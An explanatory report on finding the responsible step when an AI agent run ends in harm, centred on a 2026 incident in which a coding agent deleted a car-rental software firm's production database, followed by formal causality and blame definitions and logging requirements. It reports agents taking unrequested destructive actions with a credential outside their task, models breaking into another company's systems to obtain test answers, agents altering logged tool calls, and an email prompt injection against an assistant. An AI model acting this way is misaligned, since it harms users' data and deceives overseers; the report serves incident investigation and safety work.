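# Finding the responsible step when a long AI agent run ends in harm

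## Agent runs and an example of one that caused harm

A language-model agent is a program that works on a task through a series of actions, each chosen by a language model. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and operate computer systems. One task can take hundreds of actions. When a task ends in harm, the action that caused the harm is often different from the one that made it visible. Researchers call the search for the responsible action "failure attribution".

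A language model only takes in text and produces more text. A second program around it, which engineers call a harness or scaffold, turns it into an agent. The harness gives the model a description of the task and a list of tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a connection to a database. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the tool and specifies its inputs. The harness runs the call on a real machine and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next call. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer, when the run reaches a limit on time or cost, or when a person stops it. A tool call can do anything allowed by the machine and by any passwords the agent can access.

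A step is one action together with the result it gets back. The full sequence of steps, from the task to the end, is a trajectory, or simply a run. If x is the task, a₁ the first action and o₁ the result that comes back (the observation), then a run of T steps looks like this:

x, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, a_T, o_T

The model chooses each action after reading the earlier part of the run, or as much of it as fits in its input. A mistake in a₃ therefore becomes part of the input for a₄, a₅ and later actions.

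Runs get long because ordinary work consists of many small actions. To fix one bug, a coding agent may list the files in a project, open a dozen of them, search for a function, edit it, run the tests, read the error message and edit again. Each of these is a step, and each failed test starts another round. In some systems, a lead agent splits the job among other agents, each with its own loop, and what one agent reports becomes an observation for another. An investigator then has to find the responsible agent as well as the step.

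Most mistakes have no effect at first. If an agent guesses wrong about which server a password belongs to, nothing happens until a later step uses the password, and by then the guess appears in the text as if someone had checked it. People may not notice the damage until even later, when a test fails or a customer complains. An agent can also compound a wrong decision by taking further actions based on it, as Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer at Starkey Hearing, points out in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026).

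A task fails when the agent does not deliver what someone asked for, and a test or an answer key can usually detect that. Harm is damage to somebody, and it can occur even when the agent completes the task. Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space and it erases the only copy of the user's photographs. A check for free space would pass. In July 2026, TechTarget reported, two OpenAI models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to get the answers to an internal test. A grader that compared only the answers would have marked correct ones as a success. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes an agent that also destroyed a year of lecture notes. Correct page numbers would not have made up for that loss. There may be no test prepared in advance for this kind of harm, so someone first has to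 notice the damage and state what the bad outcome was.

### The PocketOS deletion of April 2026

PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live data its customers used to run their businesses. The agent was Anysphere's Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a cloud infrastructure provider. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which PocketOS founder Jer Crane posted on X on 25 April, is the fullest account of the run.

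By that account, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of a system where developers try out changes. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that a key or password was not the one the system expected. The agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of storage that holds an application's data, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It needed an API token, a string of characters that works as a password for programs, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains, and had not known that it could also delete volumes.

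The agent then sent one command to Railway's API, the interface that programs use to give Railway instructions. The command contained the token, the instruction "volumeDelete" and the volume's ID. Railway's system ran it without asking for confirmation. The command deleted the volume, which held the production database, along with the volume's backups.

Crane said the deletion took nine seconds. In an interview for *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), he recalled watching it happen on his computer and then getting texts because systems were going down. Within ten minutes he had alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, who replied that such a thing should not be possible. On Saturday morning people came to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his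 customers rebuild the missing bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. When he published his post, more than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

He had also asked the agent for an explanation. It listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The model produced this reply after the event, and whether it is reliable evidence is a separate question.

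### Where the accounts differ

Railway recovered the data, but anyone who read only Crane's post would conclude that three months of data were gone for good. The post predates the recovery and had drawn more than 6.8 million views within days. Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote in Railway's own blog post on the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the customer was running again with all its data. Crane confirmed the recovery, according to Leib's ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) described the restoration as "apparently in full". Crane and Cooper both spoke of a restoration within 30 minutes, but Cooper counted from the moment he and Crane made contact. The deletion happened on Friday afternoon, and the data was not back until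 Sunday at the earliest. The lasting damage was therefore a weekend of disrupted business and emergency work, much less than the first reports implied.

Crane based his account of the backups on a line in Railway's documentation that says wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab added that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer sets up backups, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the user interface. Both accounts of the backups could be true if Crane described what a customer could see and Abdelwahab described what Railway held. Their accounts of the token are harder to reconcile. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token gives access to everything. Abdelwahab listed narrower kinds of token, including tokens for a single project, and explained that PocketOS's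 token had access to the whole account. He conceded that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious.

Nobody disputes that Railway's API lacked a safeguard on deletion. Customers who deleted a volume through the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API took effect at once. This difference had already caused trouble eleven days before the PocketOS run. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer reported having deleted the wrong production volume on 13 April. A Railway employee replied that the API instruction "volumeDelete" worked immediately and permanently.

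It is less clear how an agent working in staging deleted production data. Aquino reported that the volume had the same name in both environments. But the command identified the volume by number, so a shared name could have misled the agent only earlier, when it chose the number. In its reply to Crane, the agent raised another possibility, that the two environments shared one volume number, and wrote that it had not checked.

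Some press coverage got basic facts wrong. Leib wrongly described Cursor as Railway's code editor and wrongly dated the incident to Saturday, the day of Crane's post. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, gives the correct date of 24 April in *Incident 1469* (2026). That entry rests on three press reports, at least two of which retell Crane's post, so they add little independent confirmation. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. The public information about the run comes from a customer and a supplier, each with a reason to stress the other's part in it.

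### The run in six steps

The rest of this report calculates with a simplified version of the run:

1. The agent reads the credential error.
2. It decides to delete the volume.
3. It searches for a token.
4. It takes the broad-powered token from the unrelated file.
5. It sends the delete call.
6. It finds the data gone.

The real run was certainly messier. Crane published the delete command and the agent's later explanation, but not a log of the run, so the number of steps is unknown. The agent must have done other work before it hit the error, and it must have read the volume's number somewhere before sending the call. Steps 2 and 3 may also have been a single step in the log, because a model can write a decision and the resulting tool call in one message. Step 6 is the loosest simplification, because Crane does not describe the agent discovering the loss, which he learned of from his screen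 and his phone.

Even in this short version, the harm becomes visible only at the end. Step 5 destroyed the data, but the agent had already chosen deletion as the remedy and picked up a token that nobody had meant for that use. At least four steps, 2 to 5, are candidates for the responsible step, and choosing among them requires a rule.

Several things that mattered to the outcome do not appear in the list, because they were in place before the run began and the agent did not bring them about:

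- The token gave access to everything in the account, though its purpose was to manage web domains.
- The token lay in a file that the agent could read.
- Railway's API deleted a volume at once, without a confirmation or a period for undoing it.
- The volume's own backups disappeared together with the volume.
- Staging and production had volumes of the same name, if Aquino's report is right.
- The rules against destructive actions existed as written instructions to the model. Cursor's documentation also advertised guardrails that can stop destructive commands, and they did not stop this one.

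Crane does not say in his post whether he had set Cursor to ask for approval before running commands. If he had not, that also belongs on the list.

People look for the responsible step for two purposes. The first is to repair the system so that the same thing does not happen again. Within days, Railway gave deletions through the API the same 48-hour delay as those in the dashboard, delayed the deletion of backups too, and promised to make the reach of each token clearer. None of this required knowing which of the agent's steps was decisive, since a delay after step 5 would have saved the data regardless of the earlier steps. Repairing the agent is harder. A developer who wants to stop a model from choosing deletion as a remedy, or from using passwords it comes across, has to know whether the run went wrong at step 2 or step 4, because these call for different training or restrictions.

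The second purpose is to decide who is accountable for the harm. In this case the parties gave different accounts from the start. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, contacted lawyers and left the question of the model's role for later. Cooper, in a statement to ABC News, described a "rogue customer AI" to which someone had given a token with full permissions. Abdelwahab traced the deletion to the agent's interpretation of its task, which had drifted from what the user asked. The AI Incident Database names Cursor, Anysphere and Anthropic as the alleged developers, and PocketOS and Crane as the deployer, the party that put the system to use. It also lists PocketOS as a victim. Aquino reported that Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on responsible AI, holds that only humans can be accountable for what an AI system produces. On that view, identifying the step does not settle who is accountable.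 At step 4, for example, the agent took a token that Crane had left in a file and that Railway had issued with more permissions than its purpose required, and the model that used it came from Anthropic.

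## What it means for one step to be responsible

Researchers have proposed several rules for choosing the responsible step, and these rules give different answers for the PocketOS run. Most build on the idea that a step caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without it.

### The earliest decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the definition that most later work uses. They also published Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs in which experts marked the responsible agent and step. Let τ be a run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Take a mistaken action by agent i at step t and replace it with a correct one. Leave the earlier steps as they were, and adjust the later ones "accordingly to ensure correctness". Call the changed run τ(i,t). The mistake is a decisive error if the change turns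 failure into success:

Δ(i,t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0; otherwise Δ(i,t) = 0

A run may contain several decisive errors, and Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest:

t* = min { t : Δ(i,t) = 1 }

For the PocketOS run, let Z be 1 if the production data is gone. Step 1 is not a mistake, since the agent only reads an error message. Step 2 is decisive because the agent could have reported the credential problem and asked what to do, and the data would have survived. Steps 3, 4 and 5 are also decisive, because the agent could have stopped looking for a token, not used the one it found, or checked what the volume held before sending the call. By step 6 it is too late to save the data, so the decisive errors are steps 2 to 5, and the earliest-error rule gives step 2.

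The phrase about adjusting later steps can be read in two ways. In the first, we assume that every later action is correct, so almost any mistake before the damage is decisive, even one the agent corrected a moment later. In the second, we correct only step t and let the agent continue on its own, as *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does in its version of the definition. Step 2 might then fail the test, because an agent inclined to fix credential errors by deleting things could make the same decision one step later. On this second reading, the answer depends on the agent's tendencies, which we can only learn by running it again.

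*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a Who&When run whose marked error did no lasting damage, because the lead agent recovered by handing the work to a different agent. The run never recovered from a later error about a file path. Barke and colleagues instead look for the earliest failure in the causal chain from which the agent does not recover. In the PocketOS run that is again step 2, because the agent never reversed its decision to delete.

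### The point of no return

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the moment at which failure becomes inevitable. Write τ≤t for the run up to and including step t, and τ′ for a feasible way of continuing it. In the notation used above, their definition is:

t* = min { t : Z(τ≤t followed by τ′) = 1 for every feasible τ′ }

After each of steps 2, 3 and 4 of the PocketOS run, the agent could still have dropped its plan. After step 5, no continuation brings the data back, so step 5 is responsible under the inevitability rule, three steps later than under the earliest-error rule.

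In a multi-agent example from Chen and colleagues, one agent invents a fact at step t, and a second agent, whose job is to verify such facts, misses it at step t+2. They attribute the failure to the verifier because the run was recoverable until then. Under the earliest-error rule, the responsible step would be t.

Which step counts as responsible depends on what counts as a "feasible" recovery. Chen and colleagues seem to count a recovery as feasible only if some component had the task of making it, a judgement about roles that the formula does not contain. Read literally, the word would cover any correction that was possible in principle. An agent that answers questions can correct itself until it submits its answer, so failure would become inevitable only at the very end of most runs. Yet in two of the three agent systems they studied, the steps they marked are mostly near the beginning.

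The answer also depends on which outcome is being considered. Step 5 made a weekend without data inevitable, but it did not make the loss permanent, since Railway restored the data. Under the 48-hour delay that Railway introduced afterwards, the same call would have left two days to save the data, so the point of no return would have fallen outside the run.

Nobody can directly observe that a failure was inevitable, because the record of a run shows only what happened. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, therefore treats an error as only "empirically" unrecoverable, meaning that the researchers never saw the agent recover from it.

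In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) proposes that the responsible step is the "point of commitment", the latest step at which letting the agent decide again still has a measurable chance of rescuing the run. In his example, a customer-support agent decides to grant an improper refund and then issues it. Shah regards the call that issues the refund as a mechanical consequence of the decision. Suppose, with invented figures, that the PocketOS agent would avoid the deletion in 60 per cent of reruns from step 2, 30 per cent from step 4 and almost none from step 5, when it already has a plan and a token. The point of commitment would then be step 4.

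### Where the "but for" test breaks

Lawyers call the underlying idea the but-for test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes it as asking whether the victim would have been harmed as she was without the defendant's action. *CausalFlow* (2026), a method for repairing failed runs, applies the same test to agents. It replaces a step with several corrected versions, reruns what follows, and counts the step as responsible if at least one version leads to success. The test works adequately on a single chain of events but poorly on several other structures.

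**Two sufficient causes.** If two agents working for PocketOS had sent delete calls for the same volume at the same moment, correcting either call alone would not have saved the data. The but-for test would then wrongly imply that neither call caused the loss. Anglo-American courts hold both people liable when each is culpable and did enough to cause the harm.

The but-for test gives the wrong answer in cases of pre-emption, where a backup would have caused the same harm. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, use a well-known example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have shattered it otherwise, so by the but-for test Suzy's throw was not a cause. A single agent can create the same problem. If the delete call at step 5 had failed, the PocketOS agent might have sent it again, and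 then correcting step 5 would not have saved the data. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, David Lewis revised his 1973 counterfactual theory quite radically in response to doubts about how it dealt with such cases.

**Omissions.** A list of steps contains only what agents did. If omissions also count as causes, far too many qualify: the data would have survived if the agent had asked Crane first, if Cursor's guardrails had stopped the command, or if a colleague had happened to look at the screen. The law usually holds people liable for failing to prevent a harm only if they had a particular duty to prevent it, for example because they had undertaken to do so or had created the danger. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, looked for such omissions in Who&When. In 58.7 per cent of the runs, a verifier or orchestrator stayed silent through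 the decisive error and was not the agent marked as responsible. Du and Chen inferred the duty to intervene from the names of the roles, so some of these agents may never have been told to check anything.

Some errors can still be corrected for a while after they are made. When one agent invents a fact and a verifier misses it, both the invention and the missed check pass the but-for test. The test gives no reason to choose between them, so Zhang et al. and Chen et al. each need a further rule about time.

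### Actual causality

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of "actual causality", the causation of one particular event, to deal with redundant and pre-empted causes. Their main idea is to apply the but-for test under a contingency, a supposition that some other things had been different. They describe a situation by variables, with an equation for each that fixes its value from the others. In the version that Chockler and Halpern use, X = x is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

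- X really had the value x, and the outcome really happened.
- Some other variables can be set so that changing X prevents the outcome. With X at its real value, the outcome must still happen under that setting, even if one also returns any of the variables between X and the outcome to their real values.
- X contains nothing superfluous. Suzy's throw can be a cause, but "Suzy threw and sneezed" cannot.

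For the two simultaneous delete calls, the contingency is that the other agent sent nothing. Correcting the first call would then save the data, so the first call is a cause. The same argument applies to the other call.

On its own, this would make Billy a cause too, since his throw would have mattered if Suzy had not thrown. The second half of the middle condition rules him out. Suppose Suzy does not throw and Billy does, but we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. The bottle stays whole, so Billy's throw does not bring about the outcome in that case. This argument works only if the model has a separate variable for each rock hitting the bottle. In a model with variables only for the throws and the shattering, Billy counts as a cause.

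An investigator of agents faces the same modelling choice. If the record shows that two agents sent delete calls but not which call took effect, the investigator cannot tell the cause from the redundant attempt. Du and Chen built test cases of this kind, which had identical transcripts and differed only in whether the second command had any physical effect. A method that reads only the transcript must give both cases the same verdict, so it gets one of them wrong.

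### Degrees of responsibility, and blame

Actual causality is all or nothing. Chockler and Halpern added a degree. Let k be the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on X alone. Then:

degree of responsibility of X = 1 / (k + 1)

If X is not a cause, the degree is 0. Chockler and Halpern illustrate degrees of responsibility with an election among eleven voters. If the winner gets all eleven votes, five voters would have to switch, making the vote 6–5, before one more switch could change the result. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the vote is 6–5 to begin with, each of the six voters in the majority is critical, so k is 0 and the degree is 1.

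These degrees need not add up to one, and in the 6–5 election they add up to six. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) has a variant in which one voter controls eight votes and another controls three, all cast for the winner. The first voter has degree 1. The second has degree 1/2, because that voter would become critical if the first split the eight votes evenly.

Two agents that send the same delete call at once each have a degree of responsibility of 1/2. In the real PocketOS run, steps 2, 3, 4 and 5 all have degree 1, because changing any one of them would have saved the data. The token's broad scope and the missing delay in Railway's API also have degree 1. The measure can therefore distinguish redundant causes from necessary ones, but it cannot rank causes that were all necessary. The Shapley value, which divides an outcome into shares, is calculated differently.

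Chockler and Halpern keep blame separate, because it depends on what the actor knew. They take every situation s that the actor considered possible before acting, work out the degree of responsibility in each, and weight it by the probability that the actor gave to that situation:

degree of blame = Σ (degree of responsibility in s) × Pr(s)

Ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. One rifle holds a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the other nine have 0. But each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10, because each thinks there is a one in ten chance that their own rifle holds the live bullet.

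According to its later explanation, the PocketOS agent guessed at step 5 that the deletion would affect only staging. Suppose it had assigned a probability of 0.1 to the volume also serving production. Its degree of blame for the loss would then be 0.1. If it had first checked where the volume was in use, that probability would have been close to 1, and so would its degree of blame for sending the call anyway. The 0.1 is an invented figure, and nobody can read such a probability directly off a language model.

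Chockler and Halpern raise the question of which of these states of knowledge should count, using the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. If we judge by what the doctor knew, the blame is zero. A lawyer would reply that the danger was well documented and that the doctor should have known. Knowledge also differed among the people around the PocketOS run, where Crane had not known what his token could do but Railway knew how its API handled deletions.

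This notion of blame still leaves out much of what people mean by the word. Chockler and Halpern deliberately ignore the actor's intentions and alternatives. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) adds that their definitions don't account for how good or bad the actor considered each outcome, and it treats blameworthiness as a separate concept.

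### Several agents acting in turn

Agents act repeatedly and respond to what has already happened, unlike voters and marksmen, who act once. Changing one action therefore also changes the reasons for later ones. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, adapted actual causality to this setting. These processes are a standard mathematical model in which several agents act over time and each sees only part of the situation. They rewrote the model as equations with explicit terms for chance. With the chance terms fixed and one action changed, the equations give the run that would have followed.

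Triantafyllou and colleagues test existing definitions on two stories. In the first, an assassin has two opportunities to poison a victim's water and always poisons it unless it is already poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first opportunity and so leaves it alone at the second. Saving the victim requires changing both actions, because an assassin who hadn't poisoned the water the first time would have done so the second time. Under the but-for definition, the cause of death therefore includes the assassin's not poisoning the water the second time. The researchers conclude that an action can belong to a cause only if the agent would have had the same information at that point in the changed run.

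In the second story, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, and the assassin sees this and poisons the wine. Halpern's modified definition tests an action by changing it while holding other actions as they really were. If the poison stays in the wine and the antidote moves there too, the victim lives, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of death. But the assassin would have switched to the water, so the bodyguard could not have changed the outcome. To exclude such cases, Triantafyllou and colleagues require that the cause and its contingency together contain nothing superfluous. Their own definition divides a but-for set of actions into a cause and a contingency. An action belongs to the cause if the agent would still have had the same information when making that choice, and otherwise to the contingency.

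They also found that the degree of responsibility can, perversely, be lower for a more persistent agent. An assassin who would have poisoned the water only once gets degree 1, while one who would have tried again gets 1/2, because the second attempt counts as an additional change. In the PocketOS case, an agent that would have resent a failed delete call would be half as responsible as one that would have given up. Triantafyllou and colleagues leave an agent's own contingent actions out of the count, so the degree is 1 in both cases.

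Simulations of the card game Goofspiel measured how often these problems arise. In games with twelve actions in total, most runs had at least thirteen actual causes under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, and in most runs at least four of those causes contained something superfluous. Correcting for such violations changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by a total of up to 50 per cent under one attribution method and up to 112 per cent under another.

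A card game has known rules, and the simulation had a complete model of the players. Nobody has comparable equations for a language model using a company's computers. Even in the formal setting, several sets of equations can fit the same observed behaviour but imply different counterfactual runs, so the choice of model affects who is identified as a cause. Searching for causes also takes a lot of computation, which Triantafyllou and Radanovic later worked on reducing in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023). Investigators of real agents can still use these examples as warnings about how changing one step affects the steps after it.

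### Three questions behind one word

The word "responsible" covers three questions: which step made the difference, which step was wrong given what the agent could know, and who should answer for the harm. The definitions above mostly address the first, though some also rely on an unstated standard of conduct. Zhang and colleagues count only mistakes, so someone has to decide what a mistake is. Chen and colleagues hold the verifier responsible because checking was its job.

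Steps 2 to 5 of the PocketOS run made an equal difference to the outcome, but they were not equally wrong. At step 2 the agent chose an irreversible fix that nobody had requested, without checking what the volume held. At step 4 it took a credential from a file unrelated to its task, which was wrong whatever the credential allowed it to do. Searching for a credential at step 3 is harder to condemn, because agents often need one for legitimate work. Step 5 carried out the earlier decision, but it was also the last chance to check the volume's number.

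A step can be wrong without making a difference to the outcome, or the reverse. If the agent had taken the token and never used it, taking it would still have been wrong, but nobody would have been harmed. If Crane had mistaken that exact volume for a staging copy and told the agent to delete it, the agent's call would have destroyed the data even though the agent was following instructions.

Du and Chen separate these matters using four headings from the law of negligence: duty, breach, causation and harm. They built a multi-agent system for mathematics problems. Several solvers pass their answers to an aggregator, which has a declared duty to combine them correctly. In 138 of 145 incidents, a solver and the aggregator shared responsibility. This follows partly from the design, since an agent with a duty to prevent errors becomes a joint cause of most errors it lets through. In another test,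 they kept the causal facts fixed and changed only the standard of duty, and the finding of who was culpable flipped in 69.8 per cent of cases. A verdict about an agent's step is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which standard of duty was applied.

Who should answer for the harm depends on more than the steps in the run. The law distinguishes a factual cause from a "proximate" cause, which is close enough to the harm to support liability. Scholars dispute whether that closeness is a matter of fact or policy.

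### For and against the earliest error

The convention of choosing the earliest decisive error is useful because it gives one answer per run, so researchers can compare methods on the same answer key. Later errors also often result from the first, and fixing only those leaves their cause in place. *DCFA* (2026), which describes another attribution method, calls the decisive error the most actionable point for repair. The PocketOS run partly supports this. An agent that had learned not to take this token might have found another way to delete the volume, but an agent that did not see deletion as a remedy would have had no reason to take the token.

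The first objection is that a failed run may not have a single responsible step. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that several different repairs could each rescue the same failed run. They also reviewed 29 of the Who&When labels and judged 14 uncertain, some for more than one reason. In nine of the 14, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own plan and its own possible decisive error. In five, the fault involved two agents, as when one asked the other to click a button that did not exist and the other clicked something unrelated. In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the marked step.

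In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently mark every step they thought had led to failure in 289 runs. The experts differed in up to about 60 per cent of cases, often because they had different ideas of what a correct run would look like. For instance, one might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would accept writing code. Their disagreement shows that "mistake", on which the earliest-error rule depends, is not a fixed property of a step. However, they might have differed less about the earliest error, since they could mark as many steps as they liked. Chen and colleagues asked for a single step, and their annotators' first judgements agreed only moderately well, with a score of 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The score for the responsible agent was 0.72.

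The fact that a step came first is also a weak reason to think it is the best place to intervene. In the PocketOS run, for instance, the agent's first error was at step 2, but Railway's delay on deletions acts on step 5. When several steps qualify, *DeFA* (2026), a method that maps how errors spread through a run, uses a language model to compare how directly each one explains the failure, rather than automatically choosing the earliest.

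The rule stops at the beginning of the run only because the list of steps begins there. If human mistakes count, the earliest decisive error in the PocketOS case may be creating a token with access to the whole account, or designing an API that deleted data immediately. Ending the search at step 1 is a reasonable convention for a benchmark, but an investigation of harm would do better to report every decisive error together with the point of no return, because a check at any step in between could still have saved the data.

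## What has to be recorded before a step can be found

Every definition of the responsible step depends on what the agent had read and what it could still have done. In the PocketOS case, the public has only the delete command and the agent's later explanation. Outsiders cannot check where the agent found the volume's number, or whether it had read anything linking the volume to production.

### What a usable record contains

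*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the information investigators need into activity logs, system documentation and access, and tool information. It also matches each item to the kinds of cause that item can reveal.

An activity log covers the inputs and outputs of the model and the harness, whose filters and parsing code can change or drop what the model receives. It includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, outside material such as web pages, and the model's written reasoning and actions, with times and identifiers. System documentation identifies the exact version of the model and harness and lists what the developer changed between versions. Tool information covers what each tool allowed, how the agent got access to it, and its state before and after use.

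| Part of the record | What an investigator can learn | Open question about the PocketOS run |
|---|---|---|
| Input to each model call | What the agent could have known | Had it read that the volume served production? |
| Actions and results | What it did, and in what order | Did it choose deletion before it looked for a token? |
| Harness logs | Whether other software blocked, changed or approved an action | Did Cursor ask anyone to approve the delete call? |
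| Versions and change logs | Whether a recent change introduced the behaviour | Had an update altered Cursor's guardrails? |
| Tool permissions | What a call was able to do | Which kind of token did PocketOS create? |
| Tool state before and after | What a call changed | What did the volume hold when the call arrived? |

No single party holds all of this. The agent's log would contain the text of the token, for example, but only Railway could look up its permissions.

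Ezell and colleagues illustrate the gaps with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in 2025. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. The public advisories don't show whether the model mistook the instructions for the user's or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. These two failures need different fixes. To tell which occurred, an investigator would need the email as the model received it, the intermediate prompts and the model's written reasoning.

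### What a replay needs in addition

Some attribution methods restore a run to an earlier step, change one thing and let it continue. To restart the PocketOS run at step 4, an investigator would have to rebuild the files, credentials and Railway account as they were then, in an environment where a second deletion would do no harm. Because websites and remote databases also change, the investigator needs copies of them, or recordings of the responses they returned, as well as a snapshot of the agent's own machine.

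The model's settings matter because a language model chooses its words partly by chance. It gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score z, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature. A low value concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens. The software then draws a token using a random number generator, which produces a fixed sequence of numbers from a starting value called the seed. By step 4 the generator may have produced thousands of numbers. Restarting it from the seed would repeat the sequence from the beginning, so the record must also include the generator's position in the sequence.

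Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports include the exact model version, temperature and seeds, and add that reconstruction may require the original runtime environment. Even then, the output may differ. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, note that models are not deterministic in practice even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the top-scoring token. They also warn that a hosted model can change while keeping the same name, so a record should give a dated version.

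### The gain from recording inputs

Chen and colleagues, whose inevitability rule appeared above, also measured how much a fuller record helps. They collected 220 failed runs from three systems: Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team of agents for each task; Magentic-One, a fixed team under an orchestrator; and SWE-Agent, a single coding agent. Software between the agents and their models copied every request and response, so each record contained every step's full input and its output, the tool logs, and metadata such as the agents' roles and the system's design.

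Experts marked the responsible component and step. Chen and colleagues then had language models try to name them while withholding parts of the record. These are the results for an attributor that could look up parts of the record as it needed them:

| What the attributor could see | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| Everything except metadata | 57% | 23% |
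| Everything except inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The difference in step accuracy between the first and last rows is nearly 30 of the 220 runs. Inputs mattered more than metadata. An attributor that sees only outputs can follow the order of events but cannot tell whether an agent ignored a warning or never received it. Chen and colleagues also reviewed Who&When, which contains only outputs, and judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21 per cent of its runs from those outputs. Allowing the attributor to rerun the system raised step accuracy to 33 per cent.

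In these tests the attributors also knew the correct answer to the task. Without it, step accuracy with the full record was 26 per cent, and someone investigating real harm may not have one. The attributors ran on models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer models may well do better, but no model can reliably recover an input that nobody saved. A complete record is also far from enough, since the attributor that had one still named the wrong step in about seven runs out of ten.

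### Missing and altered records

Records of real incidents have gaps. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research studied about 1,300 transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity. The transcripts didn't record when individual actions happened, so the investigators had to estimate the times. They also couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Agents had altered tool calls in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, though all the cases the investigators found were small tests.

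Each of these defects rules out particular conclusions. If two agents exchange messages and the record has no times, an investigator may not know whether a warning arrived before or after the harmful action. If the model is unavailable, for example because its provider has retired it, nobody can replay the run. A tool call altered in the record can mislead an investigator more than a missing one, because the investigator may have no reason to doubt it.

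Gaps in a log make it especially hard to show that something did not happen. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window, but the server that issues approvals has no matching entry. If the server's log is complete, the firm's claim is false. For another email, a storage migration has destroyed the server's log for the relevant hour, so nobody can tell whether an approval existed. Similarly, an investigator of the PocketOS run could conclude that the agent never checked what the volume held only if the log would have recorded such a check.

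### What tamper-evident logs can guarantee

To make later changes detectable, engineers link log entries in a hash chain. A hash function H turns any data into a short fingerprint that changes when the data change. Each entry e_n gets a fingerprint that also depends on the one before it:

h_n = H(h_{n−1}, n, e_n)

*aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' tool calls, uses a chain of this kind. If someone edits entry 40, its fingerprint no longer matches, and a program that recomputes the chain finds the break. But a person with full control of the log could edit entry 40 and recalculate every fingerprint from there on. To catch this, an outside party has to hold a copy of the latest fingerprint from before the edit. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes storing fingerprints on a blockchain, because everyone else has to trust the operator if the log stays within the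 operator's own systems.

The technique is much older than AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026), which seals complete records of agent sessions, traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. The technique protects entries after they are written, but it cannot establish that they were true or that none are missing. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another tamper-evident system, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. If an agent altered a tool call before the call was logged, the chain would preserve the altered version.

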